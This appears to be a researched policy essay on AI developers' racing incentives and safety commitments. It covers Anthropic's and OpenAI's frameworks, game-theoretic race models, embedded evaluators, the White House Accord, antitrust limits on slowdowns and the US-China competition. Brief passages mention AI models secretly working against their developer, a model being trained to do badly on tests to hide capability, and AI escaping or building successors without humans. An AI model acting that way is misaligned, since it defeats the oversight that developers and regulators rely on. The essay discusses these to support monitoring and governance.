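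Anthropic dropped that commitment in its *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.0*, which took effect on February 24, 2026. The new policy separates what Anthropic plans to do alone from what it thinks the whole industry should do. For AI that could help create new biological weapons, for example, Anthropic plans to extend at least its existing protections to more kinds of use. It recommends that the industry have safeguards strong enough to stop even attackers with plenty of money and staff, but it does not promise to meet that standard alone.

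An appendix sets out three rival-dependent commitments:

| Situation | What Anthropic will do |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has a "highly capable" model, or will very soon, and has clear evidence that no competitor will soon have one | Require a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, and delay development and deployment as needed, unless it no longer believes it has a significant lead |
| Anthropic has strong evidence that every competitor with such a model, or about to have one, can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained | Match or exceed those competitors' overall reduction of risk, and delay its own highly capable models until it can |
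| Anthropic has strong evidence that a competitor uses a significantly better safeguard, which Anthropic could adopt at similar or lower cost | Make a significant effort to match it, but not necessarily delay anything |

In February, a model was "highly capable" if it could fit two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one. Under Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026), effective July 8, a model qualifies if it could replace all of Anthropic's research scientists and engineers at a competitive cost. The threshold is also met if AI progress doubles in speed and automated research is a plausible reason. The three commitments did not change. In April, Anthropic also made it explicit that it may pause even if none of the commitments requires it.

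None of the commitments requires a delay if Anthropic is in a close race with a careless rival, because it would not have a significant lead and its competitors would not all have strong safeguards. But the race models predict the most pressure to cut precautions in this situation.

Anthropic's main reason for the change is that the total risk depends on every developer. It argues that if it stopped while others continued, "the developers with the weakest protections would set the pace", and careful companies would lose their ability to do safety research and benefit the public. In Gan's model, by contrast, a company that slows down alone makes a catastrophe less likely, though the model leaves out any special influence a careful company might have on its rivals or lawmakers.

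GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* gives a second reason. Under the old policy, admitting that a model had reached a dangerous level could trigger very costly safeguards or a pause, so Anthropic had an incentive not to admit it. The new policy reduces this incentive but does not remove it, because declaring a model highly capable can still require Anthropic to delay.

Holden Karnofsky (2026), in *Responsible Scaling Policy v3*, takes significant responsibility for the change. He says Anthropic could always revise the policy, and that earlier versions warned it might do so if other developers did not make similar commitments. He also accepts that Anthropic was responsible for the impression that it had bound itself to pause. A critic in the LessWrong discussion replies that the old policy read as unconditional, so making it conditional is a "massive" change.

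The critic is right that the difference matters, even if Anthropic could always amend the policy. Anthropic previously had to change the policy publicly before going ahead without adequate safeguards, but under the new version, the duty to delay can end because Anthropic's own estimate of its lead has changed.

The policy does make it harder for Anthropic to use competitors as an unstated excuse. If Anthropic decides that AI systems like its own pose a high risk, but goes ahead partly because rivals would create much of that risk anyway, it must explain how its safeguards compare with theirs and what it has done to encourage regulation. If this argument is a major factor in the decision, Anthropic's board and its Long-Term Benefit Trust, an oversight body, must both approve the risk report.

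### OpenAI's clause about less careful rivals

OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) takes a different approach. It sets "High" and "Critical" levels of dangerous capability in biology and chemistry, cybersecurity, and AI self-improvement. If another developer releases a system at either level without comparable safeguards, OpenAI may lower its own requirements in that area. It must first rigorously confirm that this has happened. It must also meet three conditions:

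- It judges that the change would not meaningfully increase the overall risk of severe harm.
- It publicly acknowledges the change.
- It keeps its safeguards more protective than the other developer's, and shares information to support that claim.

OpenAI's reason is that a rival's careless release raises the risk everyone already faces, which limits what OpenAI's own safeguards can achieve. This is often reasonable for misuse, because blocking criminals at OpenAI prevents less harm if they can get the same help from a rival's unprotected model. But it is a poor argument for weakening protection against accidents. If OpenAI's AI system escaped, the harm would be no smaller because a rival's system had also escaped.

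Fortune (2025) reported that the clause drew criticism when OpenAI published it. The forum post *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework* criticizes the framework more broadly, saying it "isn't much of a commitment" because of how it treats the level of assurance required. OpenAI also decides for itself whether a change would meaningfully increase the risk. The three conditions would be more convincing if an outsider had to agree that OpenAI had met them.

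In May 2026, OpenAI (2026) said in a separate document about complying with new laws that the Preparedness Framework remained the foundation of its approach. By August, it was rewriting the framework, according to The Free Press Journal's *OpenAI To Rewrite Preparedness Framework, Pauses Frontier RL Training*, so the 2025 clause may be changed or dropped.

### How two promises can support or undermine each other

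Suppose companies A and B each promise to keep full safeguards if they are at least 90% sure that the other is doing so. As in the assurance game, the same two promises can lead to either of two results. If both companies are that sure, each has to keep its safeguards, which gives the other a good reason to keep its own. If neither is that sure, neither company's promise requires it to keep them.

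Now suppose both companies are careful, but each thinks there is only a 70% chance that the other is. Neither promise applies. If A then cuts its safeguards, it confirms B's doubts and gives B less reason to keep its own.

A good audit could prevent this. Suppose an auditor always passes a careful company and wrongly passes a careless one 20% of the time. If B passes, A should raise its estimate from 70% to:

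0.7/(0.7 + 0.3 × 0.2) = 92%

That is enough for A's promise to apply, and an equally good audit of A would make B's promise apply too. But if the auditor passed half of all careless companies, A's estimate would rise only to 82%, and both companies would have paid for audits without being bound by their promises.

It also matters what a company must do when the evidence is unclear. Anthropic's commitment to match careful competitors applies only if it has strong evidence that they are careful. OpenAI's safeguards stay in place unless it can confirm that a rival is careless. The table compares simplified versions of these two promises:

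| What A can establish about B | A promises to match B if B is careful | A promises full safeguards unless B is careless |
|---|---|---|
| B is careful | A must be careful | A must be careful |
| Nothing certain | A is not bound | A must be careful |
| B is careless | A is not bound | A may cut its safeguards |

The second kind of promise is therefore safer when companies know little about each other. Its weakness is that one careless company can free the others to weaken their safeguards. Suppose companies A and B have safeguards that score 90 out of 100, and company C releases a dangerous model whose safeguards score 40. If A and B copied only OpenAI's rule of staying more protective than the rival, both could drop to 41. They could not then use each other as an excuse to go below 40, but they would have lost most of their advantage over C. OpenAI's condition about overall risk should prevent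 such a large drop, at least in protection against accidents.

A rival's public statements are weak evidence of what it is doing. In August 2026, after OpenAI announced its pause and new monitoring, The Next Web's *OpenAI puts a 20% compute cost on its new AI safety monitoring* reported that Anthropic said it did not need to slow down. About two weeks later, it emerged that Anthropic had paused some of its own training. A competitor that relied on Anthropic's statement could have underestimated its caution.

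Better checks can also reduce the cost of safety. Anthropic's industry recommendations would require very strong protection against the theft of advanced models. Developers bound by a safety regime they trusted would not have to guard against theft by one another, and could concentrate their security spending on attackers outside the regime.

### Three tests for any measure

A developer or regulator can ask the same three questions about any proposed safety measure:

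1. How much performance, money and time does it cost, beyond what rivals already spend?
2. Can outsiders check that a developer is using it and that it works?
3. Does it still help if only one developer adopts it?

| Measure | Extra cost | Can outsiders check it? | Does it help if one developer adopts it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Monitoring AI during training and tests | About 20% more inference compute, plus some interruptions | Only with access to internal systems | Yes, by preventing accidents with that developer's AI |
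| Blocking dangerous requests | Some legitimate requests fail | Partly, by testing the public product | Less if criminals can use a rival's model |
| Requiring human approval for every decision | Very long delays | Only with access to internal records | Yes, until the developer falls too far behind |
| Promising to match careful rivals | Little until the promise applies | Only if they can check every relevant company | No |

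A measure that costs too much for one company to adopt alone may still be suitable for a common rule. But outsiders must be able to check the measure to tell which companies are breaking the rule.

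## Can AI companies agree to slow down together?

AI developers have been promising to cooperate on safety for nearly a decade. In 2017, researchers and executives who met at Asilomar in California endorsed a list of principles, one of which asked teams building AI to cooperate to avoid cutting corners on safety standards. Demis Hassabis, the head of DeepMind (now Google DeepMind), and Elon Musk supported the list. But the principle didn't define cutting corners, and a team that broke it faced no penalty.

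OpenAI made a more specific promise in its April 2018 charter. It would stop competing with, and start helping, any safety-conscious project that shared its values and came close to building AGI first. The charter suggested a better-than-even chance of success within two years as a typical trigger. This rival-dependent commitment is rather clever, because a leader has less need to cut precautions to stay ahead once its nearest rival is helping it. But OpenAI alone decides whether a rival is careful enough and close enough, and it does not appear to have decided yet that any rival qualifies.

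Anthropic, Google, Microsoft and OpenAI founded the Frontier Model Forum in July 2023, and Amazon and Meta joined the following year. The Forum develops good practice for testing models but does not limit how fast its members develop AI. In 2025, the members agreed to share information about vulnerabilities and dangerous capabilities.

At a summit in Seoul in May 2024, 16 companies promised not to develop or deploy a model at all if they could not keep its risks below certain thresholds. But each company chose its own thresholds, and a company can easily rewrite terms it has set for itself, as Anthropic did when it revised its safety policy in 2026.

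### What would make cooperation work?

*The Role of Cooperation in Responsible AI Development* (Askell, Brundage and Hadfield, 2019) lists five conditions that make companies more likely to cooperate. The first is a company's trust that the others will cooperate too. The other four concern how much the company gains or loses in each possible outcome.

The assurance game shows how much these conditions matter. The table starts from its original payoffs (4 if both developers are careful, 1 for being careful alone, 3 for being hasty alone and 2 if both are hasty) and changes one at a time:

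| Condition | Change in payoff | Confidence in the rival needed for care |
|---|---|---|
| Original game | None | 50% |
| Shared upside: cooperating together is worth more | 4 becomes 5 | 33% |
| Low exposure: being careful alone costs less | 1 becomes 1.5 | 33% |
| Low advantage: being hasty alone pays less | 3 becomes 2 | 33% |
| Shared downside: racing together is worse | 2 becomes 1.5 | 33% |

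If all four payoffs changed at once, being careful would never be the worse choice, even for a developer certain that its rival would rush. If a developer faces four rivals and any one of them could spoil the benefits of being careful, changing just one payoff lowers how confident it needs to be that each rival will be careful from about 84% to 76%.

Askell and colleagues recommend correcting false beliefs about the race, working together on shared research problems, opening AI development to more oversight and rewarding companies that keep high standards. The earlier promises relied mostly on trust, but they gave companies little evidence to justify that trust and did even less to change their incentives.

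### What the employees asked for

In July 2026, more than 1,100 employees of leading AI companies signed a statement called *Pacing the Frontier*. They argued that AI might soon automate AI research, that capabilities could then advance faster than people's ability to control them, and that the world has no tools for deliberately slowing development across the whole frontier. They asked the US government to support an international effort to develop those tools, but did not ask anyone to slow down yet.

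The signatories include Dario Amodei, the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta AI, and Google DeepMind's chief strategy officer. They want quite different things. Leo Gao of OpenAI wrote that people must coordinate to slow the race in order to survive. John Schulman, the chief scientist of Thinking Machines, wanted companies to start designing ways to coordinate before the government got involved.

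The Decoder's *Frontier AI developers urge international coordination to pace automated research* reports that others were much less enthusiastic. Joshua Achiam of OpenAI did not know what form the tools should take and hoped they would not become excessive. Danny Sawyer of Google thought deliberate pacing would be extremely difficult and might do more harm than good, but preferred a planned approach to a panicked one.

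The statement is therefore weak evidence that these people would support any particular limit, but better evidence about whether developers can trust each other. Schulman signed partly to help establish common knowledge that coordination may be necessary. In an assurance game, a developer has more reason to be careful if it learns that senior people at rival companies want the option of slowing down.

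The statement also leaves open what "pace" means. AI Futures Project's *How to pace the US frontier* defines it as moderating when developers in a jurisdiction build AI above a specified level of capability. Under this definition, a company could release any number of products below that level without breaking the agreement.

### Amodei's three steps

Amodei proposed a fuller plan on September 12 in his essay *We Must Pace the Frontier*. The law firm Holland & Knight explains the plan's three steps in an analysis of the legal problems.

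In the first step, each developer would admit embedded evaluators, who would have offices, access badges and company laptops and would check whether the company followed safe practices. Amodei compared them to the government supervisors who work inside large banks. Anthropic committed to this step without waiting for its rivals.

In the second step, developers in democratic countries would agree on common safety standards and limits on the speed of AI progress, with help from their governments. For example, once a model could break into software at a certain success rate, it might have to pass specified alignment tests before its developer could train it further or release it. Companies could also limit the computing power they use for training, the kinds of training runs they do, or their use of AI to improve AI.

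The third step would bring in authoritarian governments, including China's. The Los Angeles Times article *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* lists the possible agreements in order of difficulty. The easiest would ban obviously dangerous uses of AI, such as making biological weapons. A harder one would require tests before release, and a still harder one would limit how fast AI systems could develop improved versions of themselves. Amodei thought a general slowdown or pause would be the hardest.

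Sam Altman called embedded evaluators a "great idea" and said OpenAI would have them too. He also accepted that AI progress should be slower than it could be, because safeguards such as monitoring take significant resources. Musk supported Amodei's call on the same day. Hassabis had already backed the ability to slow down, according to Stephanie Chan, a Google researcher who signed the July statement. Mark Zuckerberg pointed to Meta's delay of a Muse model.

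These responses were strongest on the first step, which a company can take alone. None of the executives committed his company to a particular limit on speed. Sandra Wachter, an Oxford professor of technology and regulation, thinks the coordination needed for a slowdown is "highly unrealistic" in the current state of the world. She suggests that governments instead make companies more responsible for the harm they cause, or restrict their data centres' electricity and water.

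### What the White House Accord requires

On September 29, President Trump and executives from Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. Crowell & Moring's *White House Announces AI Responsibility Accord* (2026) describes it as a single page of voluntary commitments and says Trump called the approach "self-policing". Five of the six companies are frontier developers, and the other, Nvidia, makes chips. No Chinese company signed.

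Each company promised to set up four layers of control:

1. Internal controls monitor what its models can do and whether they behave as intended, and stop them from breaking into computer systems.
2. An internal team checks that these controls work and fixes any problems.
3. An external auditor or evaluator checks them independently.
4. An independent committee of the company's board receives reports from the internal team and the auditor, and makes sure the company acts on them.

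Business Standard's *US AI accord* points out that the Accord doesn't create a common auditor or specify how to test a model. According to Yeni Şafak's *Trump signs 'Super Intelligence' safety accord with tech CEOs*, the companies promised to meet regularly to agree on standards, and the document allows that governments may later write the measures into law. The Accord sets no penalties and no limit on speed, so Gan expects it won't slow the race.

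The companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3 and set dates for some of the work, which The Jerusalem Post's *Trump's AI task force sets deadline for external auditor* lists:

| Commitment | Date |
|---|---|
| Form an internal team and hire an external auditor | December 31, 2026 |
| Announce a process for putting internal controls in place | December 31, 2026 |
| Have minimum standards for those controls | January 31, 2027 |
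| Hold a board committee meeting to review compliance | January 31, 2027 (companies "will aim to" do this) |

All six companies attended, so none had left the Accord after two months. This is mildly encouraging, but they have given up little by staying so far. The Accord could make hasty development less attractive if customers or insurers began to require a good audit. It does less to build trust between the companies, because each company's auditor reports to a committee of that company's board, and rivals may never see the results.

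### Who has let evaluators in?

Anthropic's first choice of embedded evaluator was the consulting firm Accenture, whose AI business, Faculty, would lead the work. Tom's Guide's *OpenAI and Anthropic have a plan to stop AI from going rogue* notes that Anthropic would pay Accenture for the work and that the two already ran a joint business group. Accenture would plainly fail the test set by a group of evaluators, who had argued in an open letter that embedded evaluators should have no other significant business with the companies they assess.

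Anthropic's next appointment was more independent. In October, it gave six METR researchers laptops, office space and access to internal tools roughly comparable to that of its own risk assessment teams. OpenAI followed on November 16 with agreements covering METR and three other organisations: Apollo Research, Transluce and Goodfire. The table draws on UA.News' *Anthropic grants six METR researchers employee-level access* and on a critical review of OpenAI's agreements by thezvi, in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*:

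| | METR at Anthropic | The four evaluators at OpenAI |
|---|---|---|
| **Access** | Close to an employee's, and staff are encouraged to share information | Material agreed for each project, with no access to Slack and limits on whom they can talk to |
| **Subject** | Models, safety practices and management of risk | Four narrower projects, such as whether models could secretly work against OpenAI |
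| **Publication** | Anthropic can't block a report, but can ask METR to remove certain kinds of information | Varies. Apollo will publish two reports, but Transluce can't publish results on internal-only models |

The projects at OpenAI are also short. Apollo will have six people there for four months, and Transluce's first project lasts six weeks. METR will study misbehaviour in OpenAI's largest reinforcement learning run so far, a narrower task than METR proposed. According to thezvi, none of the four projects checks whether OpenAI keeps its own safety commitments, which he considers an embedded evaluator's main job.

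The three safety researchers OpenAI fired in October see these terms as a retreat from Altman's promise. The published terms support their view, though they may be bitter about losing their jobs. OpenAI says the agreements fulfill the White House Accord, which asks only for an external auditor or evaluator, and thezvi finds that plausible.

Anthropic's arrangement is closer to what Amodei proposed, though it is small. Jacob Krell of the security company Suzu Labs argues in Global Security Mag's *Anthropic grants independent researchers employee-level access to assess AI risks* that six people can't audit a frontier developer. He expects they would spend most of their time keeping up with its internal documents, and some problems would go unreviewed. He thinks the number of evaluators should grow as models become more capable.

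### Why agreeing to slow down may be illegal

A company can delay its own model without breaking competition law, but rivals that agree to delay together may break it. Section 1 of the Sherman Act, the main American law against cartels, prohibits agreements that unreasonably restrain trade. Violations can lead to triple damages in private lawsuits and, in the worst cases, prison.

American courts judge most agreements by the "rule of reason", weighing the benefits to competition against the harm. But some agreements are illegal "per se", so a court condemns them without asking whether they did any good. These include price fixing and agreements among competitors simply to restrict output. Holland & Knight warn that a court could see a pacing agreement as an agreement to restrict output. If it did, a safety justification would probably not protect the companies.

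The Supreme Court has rejected a safety argument for limiting competition before. The National Society of Professional Engineers barred its members from competing on price, arguing that cheap engineering would endanger the public. In 1978, the Court refused to accept that competition itself could be unreasonable.

A case from 1969 is closer to a slowdown. The Justice Department accused the big American car makers of conspiring to delay equipment that would reduce pollution, and the companies settled. The case shows why the law is so strict, since a rule that let competitors slow technology whenever they said it was for the public good might have protected that scheme too.

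The table is a rough guide to the legal standing of different arrangements. The third row is especially uncertain because no court has ruled on an agreement of this kind between AI developers.

| Arrangement | Likely position under the Sherman Act |
|---|---|
| Each company admits an evaluator or delays a model on its own | Lawful, because there is no agreement between competitors |
| Companies pay for safety research together but set their own schedules | Rule of reason |
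| Companies agree on tests that a model must pass before release | Depends on whether the court sees a safety standard or a limit on output |
| Companies agree to delay their models or cap their computing power | Serious risk of being illegal per se |
| A law imposes the same limit on all of them | Not an agreement between competitors |

Existing antitrust exceptions would only partly cover an agreement to slow down. The National Cooperative Research and Production Act requires courts to judge joint research ventures by the rule of reason, and it removes triple damages if the companies notify the government. But it generally doesn't protect agreements that restrict members' research outside the venture, as a slowdown agreement would.

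Informal support from the White House would not give the companies antitrust immunity either. Oil companies accused of propping up petrol prices argued that federal officials had known about their programme, but the Supreme Court said in 1940 that even tacit approval would not have given them immunity. The companies that signed the Accord should therefore be careful about what they agree to at their regular meetings. The Defense Production Act lets the government sponsor voluntary agreements between companies and gives them a defence against antitrust claims, but the administration would have to approve such an agreement formally.

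In his essay, Amodei acknowledged the antitrust problem and suggested that the government could mediate or waive the rules. Neither Congress nor the administration appears to have done so by early December. Altman said OpenAI did not need to wait for legislation or an antitrust exemption before addressing safety. He is right about evaluators, monitoring and most testing, because each company can adopt them alone. But a company would be taking a considerable risk if, without legal protection, it promised to stop at a particular level of capability only if its rivals stopped there too.

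### What the companies proposed in November

In a new essay on November 30, Amodei turned from agreements between companies to legislation, arguing that only a law could make every developer comply. Lotz (2026), in *Anthropic CEO reveals training delay, calls for AI guardrails in new essay*, reported that Amodei presented it as the second part of his September essay.

His proposed law has five parts, according to UA.News. Companies would assess a model's risks before training it, before using it internally and before releasing it. Government agencies or licensed auditors would test the model, and a regulator could ban its release. Embedded evaluators would become compulsory. The law would also restrict AI that builds its own successors without human involvement, and deliberately slow the development of the most powerful models.

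Amodei describes two possible legal limits on AI companies. The law could limit the computing power they spend on making AI more capable, or it could forbid them to train or deploy a model above a certain level without adequate safeguards. He prefers the second, with a government agency setting the levels. A company with good safeguards could then keep going, which would reward safety research. But the agency would have to judge whether safeguards were adequate, which is much harder than counting chips.

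A few hours later, OpenAI published its own proposal, *People must remain in control of the future*, credited to Altman, the company's president Greg Brockman and OpenAI. It argues for limits on how capable superintelligence becomes relative to people. The limits could rise as safety methods improve. To pass each threshold, a developer would have to show that its safeguards were sufficient, and the first test would be whether people can monitor what the model is doing.

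OpenAI said it was making major safety decisions without knowing whether its rivals followed comparable standards, according to NDTV Profit's *Sam Altman Raises AI Superintelligence Control Question* (2026). Mint's *‘People must remain in control of future’* quotes the company's reason for shared standards, which is to avoid putting cautious developers "at a competitive disadvantage". This is harder to reconcile with Altman's view in September that OpenAI could proceed with safety work without waiting for anyone. Monitoring may not require an agreement, but a company will limit its safety measures if it doesn't know what its rivals are doing.

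UA.News notes that OpenAI did not explain the government's role or what would happen to a company that broke the rules. OpenAI's proposal could work without penalties in an assurance game if the companies could see one another's safeguards, but in a prisoner's dilemma it would need something like Amodei's regulator.

Even a regulator might struggle with companies that comply only formally. In *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, thezvi argues that risk reports are useful when a company writes them honestly, but that an unwilling company could easily produce one that met the requirements and revealed nothing. He notes that Anthropic already has one framework for complying with California's law and a separate safety policy of its own.

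### Would limits protect the companies already ahead?

Aidan Gomez, who runs the Canadian AI company Cohere, objected to Amodei's September plan because a few powerful companies in one country would agree on the standards and how fast the technology should advance. He argued that companies with shared commercial interests should not write such rules "behind an antitrust waiver". David Sacks, a former White House adviser on AI, had accused Anthropic in 2025 of using fear to pursue regulatory capture, in which an industry gains control of the rules meant to restrain it.

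Gomez has an interest in the outcome, since Cohere competes with these companies, but some rules would favour large companies. If every developer had to pay $20 million a year for audits, that would be 0.1% of revenue for a company that earned $20 billion and 20% for one that earned $100 million. If the rule applied only to models above a high level of capability, the smaller company would not have to pay until it built such a model.

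A limit on capability has a more mixed effect. If the leaders had to stop at a fixed level, a developer 8 points behind on Epoch AI's index could erase their technical advantage in about seven months at the frontier's recent rate of progress. But nobody could overtake the leaders, and they would keep their customers, data centres and well-known names. A start-up with a better idea for building powerful AI would lose the most.

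The economist Alex Tabarrok doubts that the AI companies are engaged in regulatory capture. He argues that real capture happens slowly and mostly behind closed doors, whereas people are debating AI regulation in public and many of them distrust the industry. This is a fair point about the essays, but it applies less well to the lobbying that follows them. In October 2026, a draft bill that Anthropic had been promoting in Congress leaked, and one of its lobbyists then publicly promised revisions concerning whether federal rules would override state laws. Amodei's November essay says that states should be free to set stricter rules and that complying with a federal law should not protect companies from lawsuits. Neither position would suit a company that mainly wanted protection.

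The race models make the objection harder to dismiss, because in most of them fewer competitors means less danger. A government that accepted this might tolerate some protection for the leading companies in exchange for a slower race. It would be wiser to have a publicly accountable agency set the limits openly than to let the companies set them privately. This would meet Gomez's main objection, though the agency might still depend on the companies for much of its expertise.

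### How could anyone tell that a company had slowed down?

Anthropic's six-week delay shows how little outsiders can check. Tech Trenches' *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside the company saw the original start date for pretraining or will see when it actually starts. There is some independent reason to believe in the delay, because Anthropic had already disclosed one of more than a month in the prospectus for its stock-market listing, where a false statement can have legal consequences. But rivals can't use a prospectus to check whether Anthropic is keeping to an agreed pace.

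Public benchmarks would reveal cheating too slowly. If a company promised to halve its pace but secretly continued at the frontier's recent pace of 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index, it would be only 3.5 points above the agreed level after six months. The gap would take about nine months to exceed the index's margin of error of roughly five points, and longer if the company didn't release its best models. In the example based on Fudenberg and Koh's model, a slowdown could survive a nine-month lag at a hazard of 0.15 but not at 0.11.

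OpenAI suggests using perplexity, which measures how well a model predicts text. The model reads a passage divided into *N* pieces, usually words or parts of words, and assigns a probability *p* to each piece before seeing it. Its perplexity is:

exp(−(sum of ln *p*)/*N*)

A model that always gives the correct piece a probability of 25% has a perplexity of 4, as if it were choosing among four equally likely options. Lower perplexity is better. OpenAI calls perplexity its closest approximation to a model's IQ and has decided to publish its progress over time.

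Jakub Pachocki, OpenAI's chief scientist, acknowledges that companies calculate perplexity differently. One difference is how they divide text into pieces, which can make their scores misleading to compare. Suppose two models predict a passage equally well, with log probabilities that add up to −2,000 for each. If one model divides the passage into 1,000 pieces, its perplexity is about 7.4. If the other divides it into 1,250, its perplexity is about 5.0, so it looks better even though it predicts the passage no better. An evaluator could fix this by giving both models the same secret text and dividing each total by the number of characters instead of the number of pieces.

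Perplexity would still miss some progress. It mainly tracks what a model learns in pretraining, but reinforcement learning can make a model much better at hacking or research without improving its predictions of ordinary text. Other measurements have different gaps:

| What to measure | What it would show | How a company could get around it |
|---|---|---|
| Computing power spent on capability research | How much effort goes into faster progress | By calling the work safety research, or by finding more efficient methods |
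| Perplexity on the same secret text | Progress in pretraining | By making its progress in later training |
| Scores of its best internal model on common tests | Overall capability | By withholding its best model, or training it to do badly |
| The date a new model first helps with AI research | Whether the company keeps to a waiting period | By using the model for "safety" work that also improves capability |

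More efficient research methods could greatly weaken a limit on computing power. If methods became twice as efficient in a year, a company with a fixed amount of computing power would make as much progress as if that amount had doubled. The limit would therefore have to fall over time to keep the pace of progress constant.

An embedded evaluator could close several of these gaps by comparing the measurements. For example, if a company's reported capability research stayed flat while its internal scores rose sharply, the evaluator could ask which projects had produced the improvement and read their records. METR's access at Anthropic might be enough for this check, but the terms at OpenAI would not be.

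The companies would also have to decide who sees the results. Rivals that exchanged detailed figures about their unreleased models could create a new antitrust problem, and they would learn a lot about how to catch up. The evaluator could avoid much of this by telling them only whether each company had stayed within the limit.

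## Can companies hold back while the United States and China compete?

A law that slowed every American company equally would still not bind Alibaba or DeepSeek. Opponents of a slowdown therefore argue that American restraint would let China take the lead.

Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, made one of the strongest versions of this argument in 2024. He expects superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds people at almost every intellectual task, to give those who have it "complete dominance over those who don't." If he is right, a country that finishes second with a safer system gains very little. Amodei, who now wants to pace frontier AI development, wrote in the same year that democracies should "use AI to achieve robust military superiority." *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) quotes both men as advocates of an American-led effort.

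The Trump administration has mostly taken the same side. KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026) describes Trump as adamant that regulation would hold back American innovation and help China lead. In AsiaOne's *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* (2026), Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent argues that a technological lead is the best defence against "dangerous" Chinese models that attackers are already using.

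On November 20, however, Trump announced that he and China's president, Xi Jinping, would set up "joint guardrails" on AI, without giving details. At the same press conference he said "Whoever wins SI wins", according to Global Times' *Trump speaks highly of China visit, signaling continued positive momentum in ties* (2026). SI stands for "super intelligence", the administration's name for AI. The administration now seems willing to consider limits that China shares, but not to slow American companies alone.

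The argument about China is much weaker against a short delay than against a lasting slowdown. Chinese models have trailed American ones by about seven months on average, so if every American company stopped for six weeks, the United States would lose about a fifth of its lead. If American companies instead halved their pace permanently, from 14 points a year on Epoch AI's index to 7, while Chinese companies advanced at 14, the lead would disappear in about 14 months.

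### When being behind makes a state reckless

States have often accepted shared dangers for a military advantage. President Eisenhower let American commanders in Europe use nuclear weapons against a Soviet invasion without asking him first, in case communications broke down. He knew this made an accidental nuclear war more likely. *Safety Not Guaranteed* (Stafford, Trager and Dafoe, 2022) uses this case to introduce a model of when states take such risks with new technology.

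In the model, two states compete to be the first to use a technology successfully. Each state's technical knowledge grows randomly over time, so the one behind may catch up. In every period, each state either waits to learn more or builds a version of the technology. The most powerful version it can build gives it the best chance of winning, but is also the most likely to cause a disaster that harms both states. A weaker version is safer because the state understands it better.

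One result is that making a technology safer can increase the total danger, because a state may respond by building a more powerful version. In a simplified example with invented numbers, a state can build a cautious version or a bold one. The cautious version has a 1% chance of causing a disaster and, if it doesn't, a 20% chance of winning. The bold version has a 25% chance of causing a disaster and, if it doesn't, a 50% chance of winning. As in the 2013 race model, a win is worth 1, a disaster 0 and a rival's win 1 − *e*, where *e* is enmity.

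If *e* is 0.5, the cautious version is worth 0.594 and the bold one 0.563, so the state is cautious. Now suppose researchers reduce the bold version's risk to 15%. Its value rises to 0.638, and the state switches to it:

| Enmity | Danger before the research | Danger after the research |
|---|---|---|
| *e* = 0.5 | 1% (cautious version) | 15% (bold version) |
| *e* = 1 | 25% (bold version) | 15% (bold version) |

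With *e* = 1, the state was already using the bold version, so the research makes that version safer. Stafford and colleagues find more generally that safety research is more likely to reduce the total danger when enmity is high. When enmity is low, the research must improve safety more before the benefit outweighs the extra risk-taking. But higher enmity never makes the race safer in their model.

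Stafford and colleagues also find that a close race can be safer than one in which somebody is behind. The state behind will wait if enmity is moderate, or if it has almost no chance of winning even by cutting corners. In those cases, the danger rises if it catches up. But if enmity is high and the state is only somewhat behind, it will gamble on cutting corners, and the danger falls if it catches up. They compare this to runners near the end of a race. Those far behind give up, but those slightly further ahead know they could still win by taking a shortcut.

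China may be in the second position. Chris McGuire, a former National Security Council official, says in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel* that the United States is ahead but China is close enough to believe it can catch up. The United States limits chip exports to keep China behind. According to The Standard's *As Trump basks in summit pomp, China's Xi strengthens his hand* (2026), a stricter rule took effect on the day Trump and Xi met in November.

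In the model, such limits reduce the danger if they leave China with no realistic chance of winning, or if the two governments are only moderately hostile. They could increase the danger if China stays close and its leaders regard an American victory as a catastrophe. Nobody can measure hostility between governments well enough to know which case applies. The model is therefore a reason to doubt that a larger American lead is always safer, but it doesn't show that the limits are a mistake.

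### The "suicide region"

Tan (2026) argues in *Strategic Preemption Under Shared Catastrophic Risk* that even a large shared danger won't make both sides hold back. In his model, two rivals decide when to deploy AGI, the winner takes nearly everything, and a catastrophe ruins both.

The central idea works in a much simpler game. Suppose AGI is worth 100 to the state that deploys it first and nothing to the other. Whoever deploys it, there is a 30% chance of a catastrophe that costs each state 1,000. The state that goes first can expect:

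0.7 × 100 − 0.3 × 1,000 = −230

If a state lets its rival go first, it can expect a payoff of −300. Going first is better by 70, even though both states would be better off if neither deployed AGI. If the loss from a catastrophe were 10,000 instead, the expected payoffs would be −2,930 for going first and −3,000 for letting the rival go first. The difference would still be 70 because each state bears the loss from a catastrophe whichever goes first.

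Tan uses the term "suicide region" for the conditions under which rivals deploy AGI even though they expect to lose by it. In the example, the region begins when each state's loss from a catastrophe exceeds about 233. It has no upper limit, which is why Tan concludes that a worse catastrophe makes the region larger.

The cancellation depends on each state being sure that its rival will deploy AGI if it waits. Let *r* be the probability of that, and suppose both states get 0 if neither deploys. In the example, with a catastrophe costing *D*, going first is better only if:

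70 > 0.3*D*(1 − *r*)

When *D* is 1,000, a state should go first only if it is more than 77% sure that its rival will. When *D* is 10,000, it has to be almost 98% sure. A worse catastrophe therefore does deter a state from going first if it sees a real chance that its rival will hold back.

This largely explains why Tan disagrees with Abraham, Kavner and Moon, whose 2025 model he discusses. In their model, rivals choose before the race starts, and mutual restraint can be stable if the harm from misaligned AI exceeds the advantage of going first. Tan assumes the race is already under way and treats the rival's acceleration as given. His result is a good description of two governments that each no longer believe the other might wait, but it doesn't show that the United States and China have reached that point.

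The result also depends on the symmetry between the players. Suppose A's system has a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe, B's has a 40% chance, and both states know this. With *D* at 1,000, B expects −340 if it goes first and −100 if A does, so B would prefer that A go first. But if each state believes that it is the careful one, each expects −10 from going first and −400 from coming second. The advantage of going first is then 390 instead of 70. Mutual suspicion about safety standards could therefore make the race considerably worse than Tan's model suggests, and evidence that a rival is careful could help even without a treaty.

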